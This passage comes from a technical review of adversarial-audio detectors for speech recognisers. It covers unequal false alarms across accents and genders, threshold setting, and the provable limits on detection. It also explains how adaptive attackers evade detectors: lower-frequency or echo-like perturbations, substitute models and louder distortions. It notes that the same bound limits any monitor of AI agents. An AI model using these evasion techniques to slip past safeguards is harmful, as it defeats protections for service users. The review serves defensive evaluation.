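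The first method, neural rejection, refuses a recording if its activations in the model's last internal layer differ too much from those of the training examples. The second, randomised smoothing, adds different random noise to many copies of the recording, has the model classify each one, and refuses the recording if the counts for the two most common answers are too close.

Richards and colleagues averaged the false positive rate over a wide range of thresholds. They then measured the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest averages. These are the results for 7,640 benign Common Voice clips of 13 words:

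| Method | Average false positive rate | Gap by gender | Gap by age | Gap by accent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural rejection | 33.7% | 1.4 points | 10.1 points | 27.3 points |
| Randomised smoothing, fewest copies | 11.6% | 6.9 points | 11.9 points | 17.8 points |
| Randomised smoothing, most copies | 0.1% | 0.2 points | 0.4 points | 0.3 points |

With neural rejection, the average false positive rate was 27 points higher for the most affected accent than for the least affected. Chance may account for part of this gap. The data included 14 accents but only three gender categories, and the highest and lowest of 14 noisy estimates tend to be further apart than the highest and lowest of three. US accents made up nearly half of the dataset, so some other groups may have been very small.

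Collecting more speech from a group may not be enough to reduce its false alarms. For neural rejection, the amount of training speech in an accent had almost no correlation with its false positive rate (−0.04). For randomised smoothing, the correlation was −0.65, so accents with more training speech tended to have lower false positive rates.

Richards and colleagues recommend methods like randomised smoothing because using more copies narrowed every gap, but that conclusion seems premature. A vote of 7 to 3 among 10 copies could easily be chance, so the method gives no answer, whereas it does answer when 1,000 copies split 700 to 300, which is almost certainly not chance. Using more copies should therefore also make it answer more attacked recordings. Richards and colleagues left measuring how many attacks the methods reject to future work, so their results can't distinguish a fairer detector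 from one that has almost stopped raising alarms.

Tests in several languages could provide more direct evidence. Pizarro and colleagues ran such tests, but they used a different recogniser for each language and only 100 benign clips per test, which is too few to compare small false positive rates.

### Indirect evidence from detectors of synthetic speech

Researchers have tested detectors of synthetic speech on many more voices. These detectors look for signs that speech was generated, so their error rates may not apply to adversarial audio. The error rates do show how badly a threshold can fail when the speakers and recordings change.

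In *FairSSD*, Yadav, Bhagtani and colleagues (2024) ran six such detectors on about 0.9 million benign clips from Common Voice. They set each detector's threshold on a standard benchmark, ASVspoof 2019. One detector, built on the pretrained network wav2vec 2.0, had a false positive rate of 0.23% on that benchmark, but at the same threshold it flagged at least 52% of the clips from women in their twenties with South Asian accents.

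This table shows how far that detector's false positive rate for each accent was above the lowest one for the same gender:

| Accent, speakers in their twenties | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian | 0 | 5.7 points |
| US | 7.8 points | 5.3 points |
| British | 12.4 points | 5.1 points |
| Australian | 40.0 points | 0 |
| South Asian | 52.3 points | 33.3 points |

Yadav and colleagues conclude that most of the detectors unfairly target South Asian and Australian accents. The South Asian result is more convincing because it holds for both women and men. This detector flagged Australian women far more often than Canadian women but flagged Australian men least of all, and an accent effect that strong should appear in both genders. Common Voice volunteers can contribute many clips each, so a few people and their microphones may dominate some groups.

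The six detectors that Yadav and colleagues tested had an average false positive rate of 82% on benign speech from people who stutter. But these clips came from podcasts, and the researchers didn't test fluent speech from the same podcasts. One of the detectors also flagged every Common Voice clip, whoever was speaking. The recording source could therefore explain much of the 82%, and we can't tell from this study how much stuttering adds.

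Detectors differ in whether they wrongly flag men or women more often. In *Gender Fairness in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026), the AASIST detector flagged 35.8% of benign male speech and 27.9% of benign female speech, while another detector flagged women more often, by 8.6 percentage points. In *SCDF*, Staněk, Srna and colleagues (2025) also found differences by sex, age and language.

Training data may explain why the direction of the gender gap changes. Fursule, Nallaguntla and colleagues (2026), in *What You Train Is What You Get*, trained 384 detectors on different mixtures of male and female speech. When the training set had all the female speech and a quarter of the male speech, the false positive rate was 1.2% for women and 3.7% for men. With the proportions reversed, it was 4.2% for women and 0.9% for men. For 31 of the 32 attacks, the detectors did worse on whichever gender had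 less training speech. Seven of the attacks add adversarial perturbations, so this is closer to direct evidence about detecting adversarial audio. However, the perturbations are added to fake speech, so a detector could succeed by recognising the fake voice.

Much less is known about which languages set off false alarms. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), which describes a large detector of generated audio, reports false alarms on Polish read speech. It also includes a test on four Indian languages, but that dataset contains no real speech, so the test could not measure false alarms.

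Detectors that count an unusual accent as evidence of fake speech could cause false alarms. The detector in *Synthetic speech detection in Brazilian Portuguese through accent-related features* (2026) looks for mistakes that speech generators make with regional accents. This is a sensible way to find fakes, but someone who grew up in one region and moved to another might have a mixed accent that looks like such a mistake.

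Speech recognisers also make more errors for some groups of speakers than for others. Yadav and colleagues cite earlier studies that found bias by gender, age, speech impairment, race and accent. Jurafsky and Martin report a much higher error rate for interviews with African American speakers than for audiobooks. This fits the pattern, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of dialect from that of conversation versus reading aloud.

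A detector that compares transcripts is likely to raise more false alarms for groups of speakers whose transcripts change more when the audio is altered. AequeVox, a testing method described in the survey *Fairness Testing* (2022), measures something close to this by altering speech from different groups and comparing how much the recogniser's error rate rises for each. Running a similar test with a detector's own alterations would show which speakers it is likely to flag, without generating any attacks.

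### Text that nobody spoke

A recogniser can produce a fluent sentence from benign audio that contains no speech. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, using 26,963 recordings of street sounds, background noise and other audio.

Whisper has a filter for such recordings, which discards the text if the model gives more than a 60% probability that there is no speech *and* the average log-probability of the tokens is below −1 (a typical token probability of about 37%). Invented text therefore gets through when the model gives its tokens a high probability. The filter missed 72.6% of the recordings with the small version of Whisper and 86.9% with the large one.

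These figures count recordings that passed the filter, and Aparin and colleagues didn't read each transcript to confirm that it was invented. One of the three collections also includes some human sounds and music. Removing those clips lowered the large model's rate there only from 75.0% to 73.6%, so they explain little of the result.

Text that a speech recognition model invents would probably cause false alarms in a detector that compares the transcripts of a recording and a slightly altered copy. The invented words have little connection to the sound, so a small change to a recording of a vacuum cleaner could produce an entirely different sentence. A detector that flags low confidence might miss invented text, because the model can give it a high confidence score.

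A voice assistant can avoid most of these false alarms by discarding any recording without speech before it checks for attacks. This would also stop commands hidden in instrumental music. An audio-language model that people use to identify birdsong or describe music can't discard those recordings.

### What an average false positive rate hides

Suppose a detector flags 1% of all benign requests. Its false positive rate could be 0.5% for nine tenths of speakers and 5.5% for the rest, because 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 5.5% = 1%. The smaller group would then receive 55% of all false alarms.

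Here is how that difference would affect individual speakers if each request were independent:

| | Nine tenths of speakers | One tenth of speakers |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Chance of a false alarm in 20 requests | 10% | 68% |
| Chance of three false alarms in a row | 1 in 8 million | 1 in 6,000 |

The requests probably aren't independent, since people keep the same voice and usually the same phone. In the extreme case, a 5.5% false alarm rate would mean that the detector flags every request from about one person in eighteen and none from anyone else. If the service locks an account after three alarms, those people could never use it. Asking people to try again only helps when the cause is temporary, such as noise from a passing lorry.

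False alarms can also make the staff who investigate them less careful. If most alarms about one group of callers turn out to be false, staff may start letting those callers through without checking. Those customers would then have less protection against real attacks, on top of the annoyance of the false alarms.

Measuring these differences requires enough speech from every group. Showing that the false positive rate is below 0.1% for each of 14 accents would take about 42,000 benign clips with no false alarms, preferably from thousands of speakers. This would still take less work than many tests of detection because, as Richards and colleagues point out, measuring false alarms doesn't require an attacker.

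### Setting thresholds on real recordings

The most obvious remedy is to set the threshold using recordings from the service, with its own phones, rooms and customers. A few undetected attacks in that sample would matter little if attacks are rare. Keeping the recordings raises privacy concerns, and they won't include people the service has already driven away.

Developers can't assume that a detector's original training data covered these conditions. *VoiceSHIELD-Small* (2026), which describes a detector of malicious speech, reports that all of its audio was studio quality and that the range of accents is undocumented. Better data can help a lot. When Wang and colleagues added benign YouTube clips to their training data, their false positive rate on such clips fell a lot, but it was still far too high for most services.

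A single threshold lenient enough to spare the noisiest callers false alarms also lets more attacks through for everyone else. The operator could instead set a threshold for each condition, such as one for telephone calls and another for a phone app. The service usually knows how the audio arrived, so this doesn't require guessing anything about the speaker. However, attackers can choose whichever route has the most lenient threshold.

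Separate thresholds for each group of speakers are harder to justify. *Towards Trustworthy Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) found that adjusting thresholds reduced the gap in false positive rates between men and women by 54–75% on one dataset, without lowering accuracy. But when Fursule and colleagues used unbalanced training data, with all the female speech and a quarter of the male speech, separate thresholds weakened detection of fake male voices. Both false positive rates came to 1.2%, which meant fewer false alarms for men, but the share of fake male voices detected fell from 97.3% to 84.8%.

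No choice of threshold changed the gap in equal error rates, because each group's equal error rate is by definition a fixed point on its own ROC curve. Closing the gap requires better scores, which usually means different training data or features.

Fursule and colleagues also note that separate thresholds need a gender label for every speaker at the time of use, which many services don't have. Guessing gender or accent from a voice would add another source of error. For registered customers, it may be better to compare a new recording with the same person's earlier ones. Neural rejection had an average false positive rate of 0.5% on AudioMNIST, a collection of spoken digits in which every test speaker had also appeared in training. AudioMNIST differs from Common Voice in other ways too, so familiarity with the speakers may explain only part of the improvement.

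### A second test, or a question

An operator can run a test that needs little computation on every recording, and a stronger, more demanding test only on the recordings the first one flags. Suppose the first test flags 5% of benign recordings and the second flags 2%. The second test would then run on one benign recording in twenty, and if the two tests' errors were independent, both would flag only 0.1% of benign recordings. However, an attack escapes if either test misses it.

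The two tests need to use different evidence. Rajaratnam and colleagues' six alterations all relied on the same model, and their errors overlapped heavily. If the second test flagged 40% of the benign recordings that the first flagged, the combined false positive rate would be 2% instead of 0.1%. Measuring energy in pauses and then comparing transcripts might work better. Someone with an unfamiliar accent would usually pass the first test if their microphone was good, and a slightly hissy recording of a familiar accent would often pass the second. A person with both an unfamiliar accent and a bad microphone could still fail both tests.

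The response to an alarm can matter more than the detector's accuracy. In the bank example from the last section, every alarm led to a $5 phone call, and the detector cost $51,000 per million transfers, including missed attacks. Suppose the bank instead showed the amount and recipient on the customer's phone and asked for a tap to confirm, at a cost of $0.05 in lost time. If this stopped every flagged attack, the total would fall to about $1,500. Confirming every transfer this way would cost about $50,000, so the detector would still be useful.

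The confirmation should not depend on the same audio channel. An attacker who controls the recording may be able to add a spoken "yes", and a customer whose speech caused the false alarm may have trouble with a second spoken question. A button or PIN avoids both problems for most people, but not for those who use voice control because they can't use a screen.

If the detector wrongly flags some groups of speakers more often than others, a confirmation step is also easier to defend than a refusal. Those speakers would still have to confirm more often, but they could complete the transfer.

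### Cleaning every recording

A service can filter or compress all incoming audio before transcribing it, instead of flagging some recordings as adversarial. With this approach, called purification, nobody has to choose a threshold or respond to alarms.

Filtering all audio instead of refusing suspicious requests avoids a few refusals but makes transcripts slightly worse for everyone. Rajaratnam and colleagues describe a student project in which removing high frequencies restored the original label for 90% of Carlini and Wagner's adversarial recordings, but noticeably reduced accuracy on ordinary audio. When attacks are rare, almost all the recordings that lose quality are benign.

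The loss may also be unequal across languages. Aparin and colleagues found this when they tried to stop Whisper from inventing text, although they corrected the model's internal states instead of the sound. Their strongest correction for the large model cut the share of non-speech recordings that passed the filter from 86.9% to 27.3%. On clean English audiobooks, the word error rate rose from 2.1% to 3.7%. On two collections of Chinese speech, the character error rate rose from about 10% to between 60% and 66%, making the transcripts almost useless. They think this is partly because the correcting network had not been trained on Chinese speech. Testing only in English would have made the correction seem worthwhile.

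Adversarial training has a similar drawback. In Richards and colleagues' Common Voice experiments, a mild form lowered accuracy on benign clips from 87% to 83%, and a stronger form lowered it to 72%. Adversarial training also tended to widen the differences between groups in accuracy under attack. On AudioMNIST, where every test speaker also appeared in the training data, it tended to narrow those differences between accent groups and between age groups.

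## Does detection survive an attacker who knows the detector?

Researchers usually test a detector on attacks designed only to fool the model. Because the attacker isn't trying to hide, the perturbation may leave traces that aren't needed to fool the model. A detector that relies on such a trace could catch every attack in the test, then catch none once attackers remove the trace. After a bank deploys the detector, an attacker can read the paper that describes it or keep trying recordings until one gets through. A high detection rate is therefore weak evidence that the detector will work in service if the test didn't include an adaptive attacker, meaning one who knows the detector and tries to avoid it.

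High-frequency energy seems to be one of these unneeded traces. Rajaratnam and colleagues found that the attacks their ensemble missed had perturbations at lower frequencies than those it caught, closer to the range of speech, although none of the attacks was designed to evade detection. In *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2023) averaged the spectra of white-box perturbations over 2,000 test images for several kinds of model. When they trained a model on images without fine detail, or used adversarial training, the perturbations that fooled it moved towards low frequencies. White-box attacks tend to use whichever frequencies the model relies on. This should hold for speech too, since an attacker has no reason to add energy above 4 kHz if the recogniser ignores it.

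### Ten image detectors

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten adversarial-image detectors from seven recent papers against three kinds of attacker. The first doesn't know that the detector exists. The second knows the training method but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data. The third has everything, including the detector's parameters.

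The third attacker defeated all ten detectors. Five made the attack no harder, three made it slightly harder, and two helped only on simple images. Even against the attacker who didn't know about the detectors, six had done much worse than their developers believed, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack than the original tests.

One of the detectors was a neural network trained on examples of attacks. On handwritten digits, it caught 98.5% of the attacks designed without considering it. The attacker with full knowledge evaded it every time and needed only about 10% more distortion than against an undefended model.

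The most resistant detector ran the image classifier many times, each time with a random part of the network switched off, and flagged the image if the outputs varied. It still caught 60% of the images altered by Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack, but their second attack got past it 98% of the time. On small colour photographs, the second attack took about five times as much distortion, though still too little for a person to see.

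Keeping the detector's parameters secret didn't help much either, because an attacker could train a substitute and attack that instead. On handwritten digits, 90% of the attacks that fooled the substitute also fooled the real randomized detector, and 98% did when the attacker added 15% more distortion.

These were small image models from 2017, so the results don't prove that audio detectors must fail in the same way. But several audio detectors use the same ideas, such as a second network trained on attacks or a check of how stable the output is. WaveGuard's linear prediction also withstood one adaptive attack before a better one beat it.

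### What a fair test requires

A fair test needs an attacker who knows how the detector works and seriously tries to evade it. It also needs a stated limit on how much the attacker can distort the recording. Without one, the attacker could replace the whole recording with a clearly spoken command, which the model would act on and a perturbation detector should not flag.

The limit on perturbation size should be the same for the ordinary and the adaptive attacker, or the test can't separate the effect of knowing the detector from the effect of a louder perturbation. In *Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation*, a 2026 paper on detecting synthetic speech, the adaptive attacker could change each sample 2.5 times as much as the standard white-box attacker. The detector's equal error rate rose from 0.53% without an attack to 3.81% under the standard attack and 7.93% under the adaptive one.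 A baseline detector's equal error rate also about doubled between the two attacks, from 11.42% to 22.10%, even though the attacker's extra knowledge was about the new detector. The louder perturbation may therefore explain most of the increase between the two attacks.

The results should include how often the attack fools the model and how often the detector catches it, at a false positive rate the operator could accept. These two rates don't determine the share of attempts that both fool the model and escape the detector. If half of all attempts fool the model and the detector misses 40% of attempts, that share could be anything from zero to 40%. Researchers can measure it by counting those attempts directly. Carlini and Wagner recommend giving at least the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate. This allows comparison between papers, but a 1% rate still produces far too many false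 alarms for a busy service.

An adaptive attack can also be too weak to test a detector. An attacker who knows about the detector can always go back to the ordinary attack, so this knowledge should never leave the attacker worse off. *LMD* (2022) describes a speaker-verification detector that masks parts of the input with a trained network and checks whether the match score changes. Under an adaptive attack, the attack success rate fell from 82.8% to 3.5%, and the detector still caught the attack with an equal error rate no higher than 5.6%. These results could mean the detector is excellent, but a badly designed attack would also produce them.

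TRAIT, the detector that keeps old versions of the model, produced a similar result. In Gao and colleagues' strictest adaptive test, only 3.3% of attempts fooled the model, and TRAIT caught 95.2% of the altered inputs with a false positive rate of 2.44%. However, this test used images and a single-step attack, which Carlini and Wagner had warned in 2017 was never meant to be strong. Gao and colleagues also tested TRAIT on DeepSpeech2 with SMACK, an attack that changes the rhythm and intonation of speech. TRAIT caught 95.74% of the successful attacks at a preset false positive rate of 1%, but that attacker didn't know about TRAIT. The attacked clips came from Common Voice, while DeepSpeech2 was trained on LibriSpeech. If the benign clips also came from LibriSpeech, TRAIT may partly have been telling the two datasets apart.

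Adaptive tests of audio detectors remain rare in work from 2025 and 2026. Chen and colleagues' test of attention weights is one of the few.

### A limit on every detector

Better attacks can expose a weak detector, but there is also a mathematical limit on how well any detector can do. It depends on how different adversarial recordings are from benign ones. Suppose a detector can observe only the hiss in a recording's pauses, and the two groups look like this (the figures are invented):

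| Hiss in the pauses | Benign recordings | Adversarial recordings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 40% |
| Faint | 20% | 30% |
| Loud | 10% | 30% |

The total variation distance is the largest difference in probability that the two groups give to any set of outcomes. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (2024) writes it as

TV(P₀, P₁) = max over A of |P₀(A) − P₁(A)|

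where P₀ is the distribution of benign recordings, P₁ that of adversarial ones, and A any set of recordings. (Strictly, mathematicians use the supremum, which also covers cases where no single set reaches the largest value.) In the table, the largest difference comes from putting faint and loud hiss together. They make up 60% of adversarial recordings and 30% of benign ones, so the distance is 0.3. A distance of 0 means that the groups are identical, and 1 means that they never overlap.

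Now let A be the set of recordings that set off the alarm. Then P₁(A) is the true positive rate and P₀(A) is the false positive rate. The difference between them can't exceed the largest difference for any set, so

true positive rate − false positive rate ≤ TV(P₀, P₁)

At a distance of 0.3 and a false positive rate of 1%, no detector can catch more than 31% of attacks, however much data or computing power its developers have.

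The actual detection rate can be much lower than 31%. In the hiss example, the best rule with a 1% false positive rate flags one in ten of the recordings that have loud hiss, and it catches only 3% of attacks. Reaching 31% would require a trace that appears in 30% of attacks and never in benign audio.

*Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026), a paper on monitoring AI agents, points out that the same bound applies to any evidence a monitor receives. MEH-FEST on a telephone line is an extreme case. The distance between benign and adversarial scores there is close to zero, so no threshold can do better than flagging calls at random.

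The bound also works in reverse, so a detector's results give a minimum distance between attacks and benign recordings. *On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples* (2022) relates this distance to the ROC curve, where it equals the largest vertical gap between the best possible curve and the diagonal. If a detector catches 95% of attacks at a 5% false positive rate, the distance is therefore at least 0.9. Many published attacks must be at least this far from the benign recordings in the same test. But the distance applies only to the attack method tested, and an adaptive attacker can choose a different method.

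### When a perturbation resembles natural noise

Operators should worry most about an attacker who chooses a perturbation that resembles something common in benign recordings, such as street noise or the echo in a kitchen. The harder the two are to tell apart, the more benign recordings a detector must flag to catch the attack.

This matters more if the operator wants to protect every group of speakers, not only the average. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) analyzes the equivalent problem for software that detects AI-written essays. If a university wants a false positive rate below 1% for every student, the student whose writing is closest to the AI's limits how many AI-written essays the software can catch. If the distance between that student's writing and the AI's is 0.05, the software can catch at most 6% of them.

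The same calculation applies to sound. Suppose adversarial recordings are at a distance of 0.3 from benign recordings as a whole, but only 0.05 from calls made in rooms with a strong echo. A detector that flags 1% of all benign calls might catch up to 31% of attacks. If it must also flag no more than 1% of the calls with echo, it can catch at most 6% of attacks. The stricter the limit on false alarms for people in echoing rooms, the fewer attacks that imitate echo the detector can catch.

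However, a perturbation that sounds like echo isn't necessarily close to real echo in this sense. The attacker has fitted it to a model, and real echo almost never makes a speech recogniser output a chosen sentence. A detector that runs the model can use this difference, so its limit may stay high even when the signal alone contains little evidence. Nobody seems to have measured how close an attacker can get to natural recordings while still controlling the output. Measuring this would be hard because a five-second clip has 80,000 samples and the distance depends on every pattern among them.

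### Is detecting attacks easier than resisting them?

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that a detector that works against every perturbation up to size ε can be turned into a classifier that gives the right answer under every perturbation up to size ε/2. The two tasks are therefore closely related, although people often choose detection because they think it's easier.

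"Works" has an exact meaning here. The system must accept the original input and classify it correctly. For every altered version within distance ε, it must either raise an alarm or still give the right answer. The new classifier then handles an input, which may be an altered one, in two steps:

1. Run the detector. If it raises no alarm, use the model's answer.
2. If it raises an alarm, search all inputs within ε/2 for one that it accepts, and use the answer for that one.

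The search always finds an input the detector accepts, because the detector accepts the original, which is within ε/2 of the altered input. If the search finds a different input first, that input is also within ε/2 of the altered one, so it is at most ε from the original. Any input the detector accepts at that distance gets the right answer. The same reasoning applies to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

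Nobody could run this classifier in practice, because its search would cover 3^80,000 recordings even if each of the 80,000 samples in a clip could take only three values. Tramèr argues that the result is still useful because researchers don't know how to make classifiers more robust by spending more computing time on each input. Robustness seems to be limited by training data, and the classifier needs no more data than the detector. A claim about a detector's robustness should therefore be about as surprising as the claim about a classifier's robustness that it implies.

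He checked 14 published image detectors in this way, and 12 implied classifiers far more robust than the best then known. Testing against adaptive attacks did not guarantee a credible result. One detector had a 20% false positive rate and missed 19% of adaptive attacks, and its classifier made errors on 5% of ordinary images. These failures add up to at most 44%, which implies that the system was robust on at least 56% of images. The best classifier was robust on 10%, at half the perturbation size. In another test of the same detector, on handwritten digits, the attacker could change an image by more than the average distance to the nearest image of a different digit. Such an attacker should be able to reduce any detector to guessing, so the attack used in the test must have been weak.

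It is less clear whether the theorem applies to audio than to images. It needs a measure of distance in which two steps of ε/2 never add up to more than ε. The largest change to any sample is such a measure, but one based on what people can hear may not be, since two inaudible changes can add up to an audible one. Tramèr notes the same difficulty for stickers that attackers place in front of a camera. It is also unclear how to measure distance for echo or loudspeaker playback.

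The argument seems to carry over to transcripts if a fixed rule defines which ones are acceptable, but such a rule is much harder to write for the open-ended replies of an audio-language model. The argument also applies only to detectors meant to stop every error. A detector meant only to stop an attacker from choosing the sentence the model outputs might be easier to build. No one appears to have repeated Tramèr's comparison for audio detectors, so it is a reason to suspect very high detection rates, but doesn't prove them wrong.

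### The price of evasion

A detector doesn't have to be unbeatable to be worth having. Defenders can reply that evasion has a price, and that some attackers won't be able to pay it. This table compares the price across detectors:

| Detector | Detection under an adaptive attack | Cost to the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| MEH-FEST, quieter perturbation | Misses rise from 0% to 93% | Attack success rate falls from 90% to 42%; computing time rises from 31 to 144 hours |
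| MEH-FEST, second kind of evasion | Misses rise from 0% to 100% | Attack success rate falls from 90% to 77%; computing time rises from 31 to 55 hours |
| Separate transcript of part of the clip | Catches nothing in a 2020 re-evaluation | Very little extra perturbation |
| WaveGuard, quantisation | AUC falls to 0.11 | Perturbation 9 dB louder |
| WaveGuard, mel inversion | AUC falls to 0.48 | Perturbation 30 dB louder |
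| FIRM | AUC stays at 0.963 or more | Exact attack took too much computing to try |
| DistriBlock | Accuracy falls to 45–61% | Much louder perturbation |
| Attention weights | True positive rate falls from 93% to 69% | Attack success rate falls by at most 10 points |

The rows don't form a ranking, because the attackers had different targets and limits, and some tried harder than others. WaveGuard's results are among the more believable, since its attackers succeeded every time once they could make the perturbation loud enough. Results would be harder to trust if the attack never succeeded at any volume.

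Whether the added difficulty of evading a detector deters anyone depends on the attacker. Loudness matters little to someone who uploads a file, and failed attempts matter little unless the service locks accounts. Computing time seems to be the weakest deterrent, since it is a trivial expense for anyone trying to steal $10,000. Chen's 144 hours covered 468 recordings, or about 18 minutes each on a 16-core machine, compared with 4 minutes for the ordinary attack.

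Making an attack transfer between models may be harder. An attacker who can't obtain the bank's recogniser has to fit a recording to another model and hope it also works on the bank's, and Zeng and colleagues failed to fool two recognisers at once. A randomised detector creates a similar problem even for an attacker with full access, and Carlini and Wagner thought this was why the random image detector resisted them best. FIRM's random filter and FraudWhistler's white noise also held up relatively well. But Tramèr warns that randomised defences are hard to evaluate, so some of this apparent strength may come from weak attacks.

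Combining MEH-FEST with added noise could make evasion harder, because noise disrupts the quiet perturbations that MEH-FEST misses. When Chen added faint white noise to every recording before verification, the success rate of these perturbations fell from 42.06% to 7.35%, while the verifier's equal error rate rose only from 6.20% to 6.63%. To survive the noise, an attacker would probably need a louder perturbation, which MEH-FEST is more likely to catch. This is promising, but Chen made the attacks without the noise, so an attacker who prepared for both defences might still find a volume that gets past them.

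Catching evasive attacks can also mean many false alarms for the people who use the service. In the hardest case of the second kind of evasion in the table, the detector missed every attack when Chen set the threshold by his usual rule. A threshold he chose by hand after looking at the results cut the misses to 32%, but it also flagged 34% of benign clips. A bank that used this threshold would stop about one honest caller in three.
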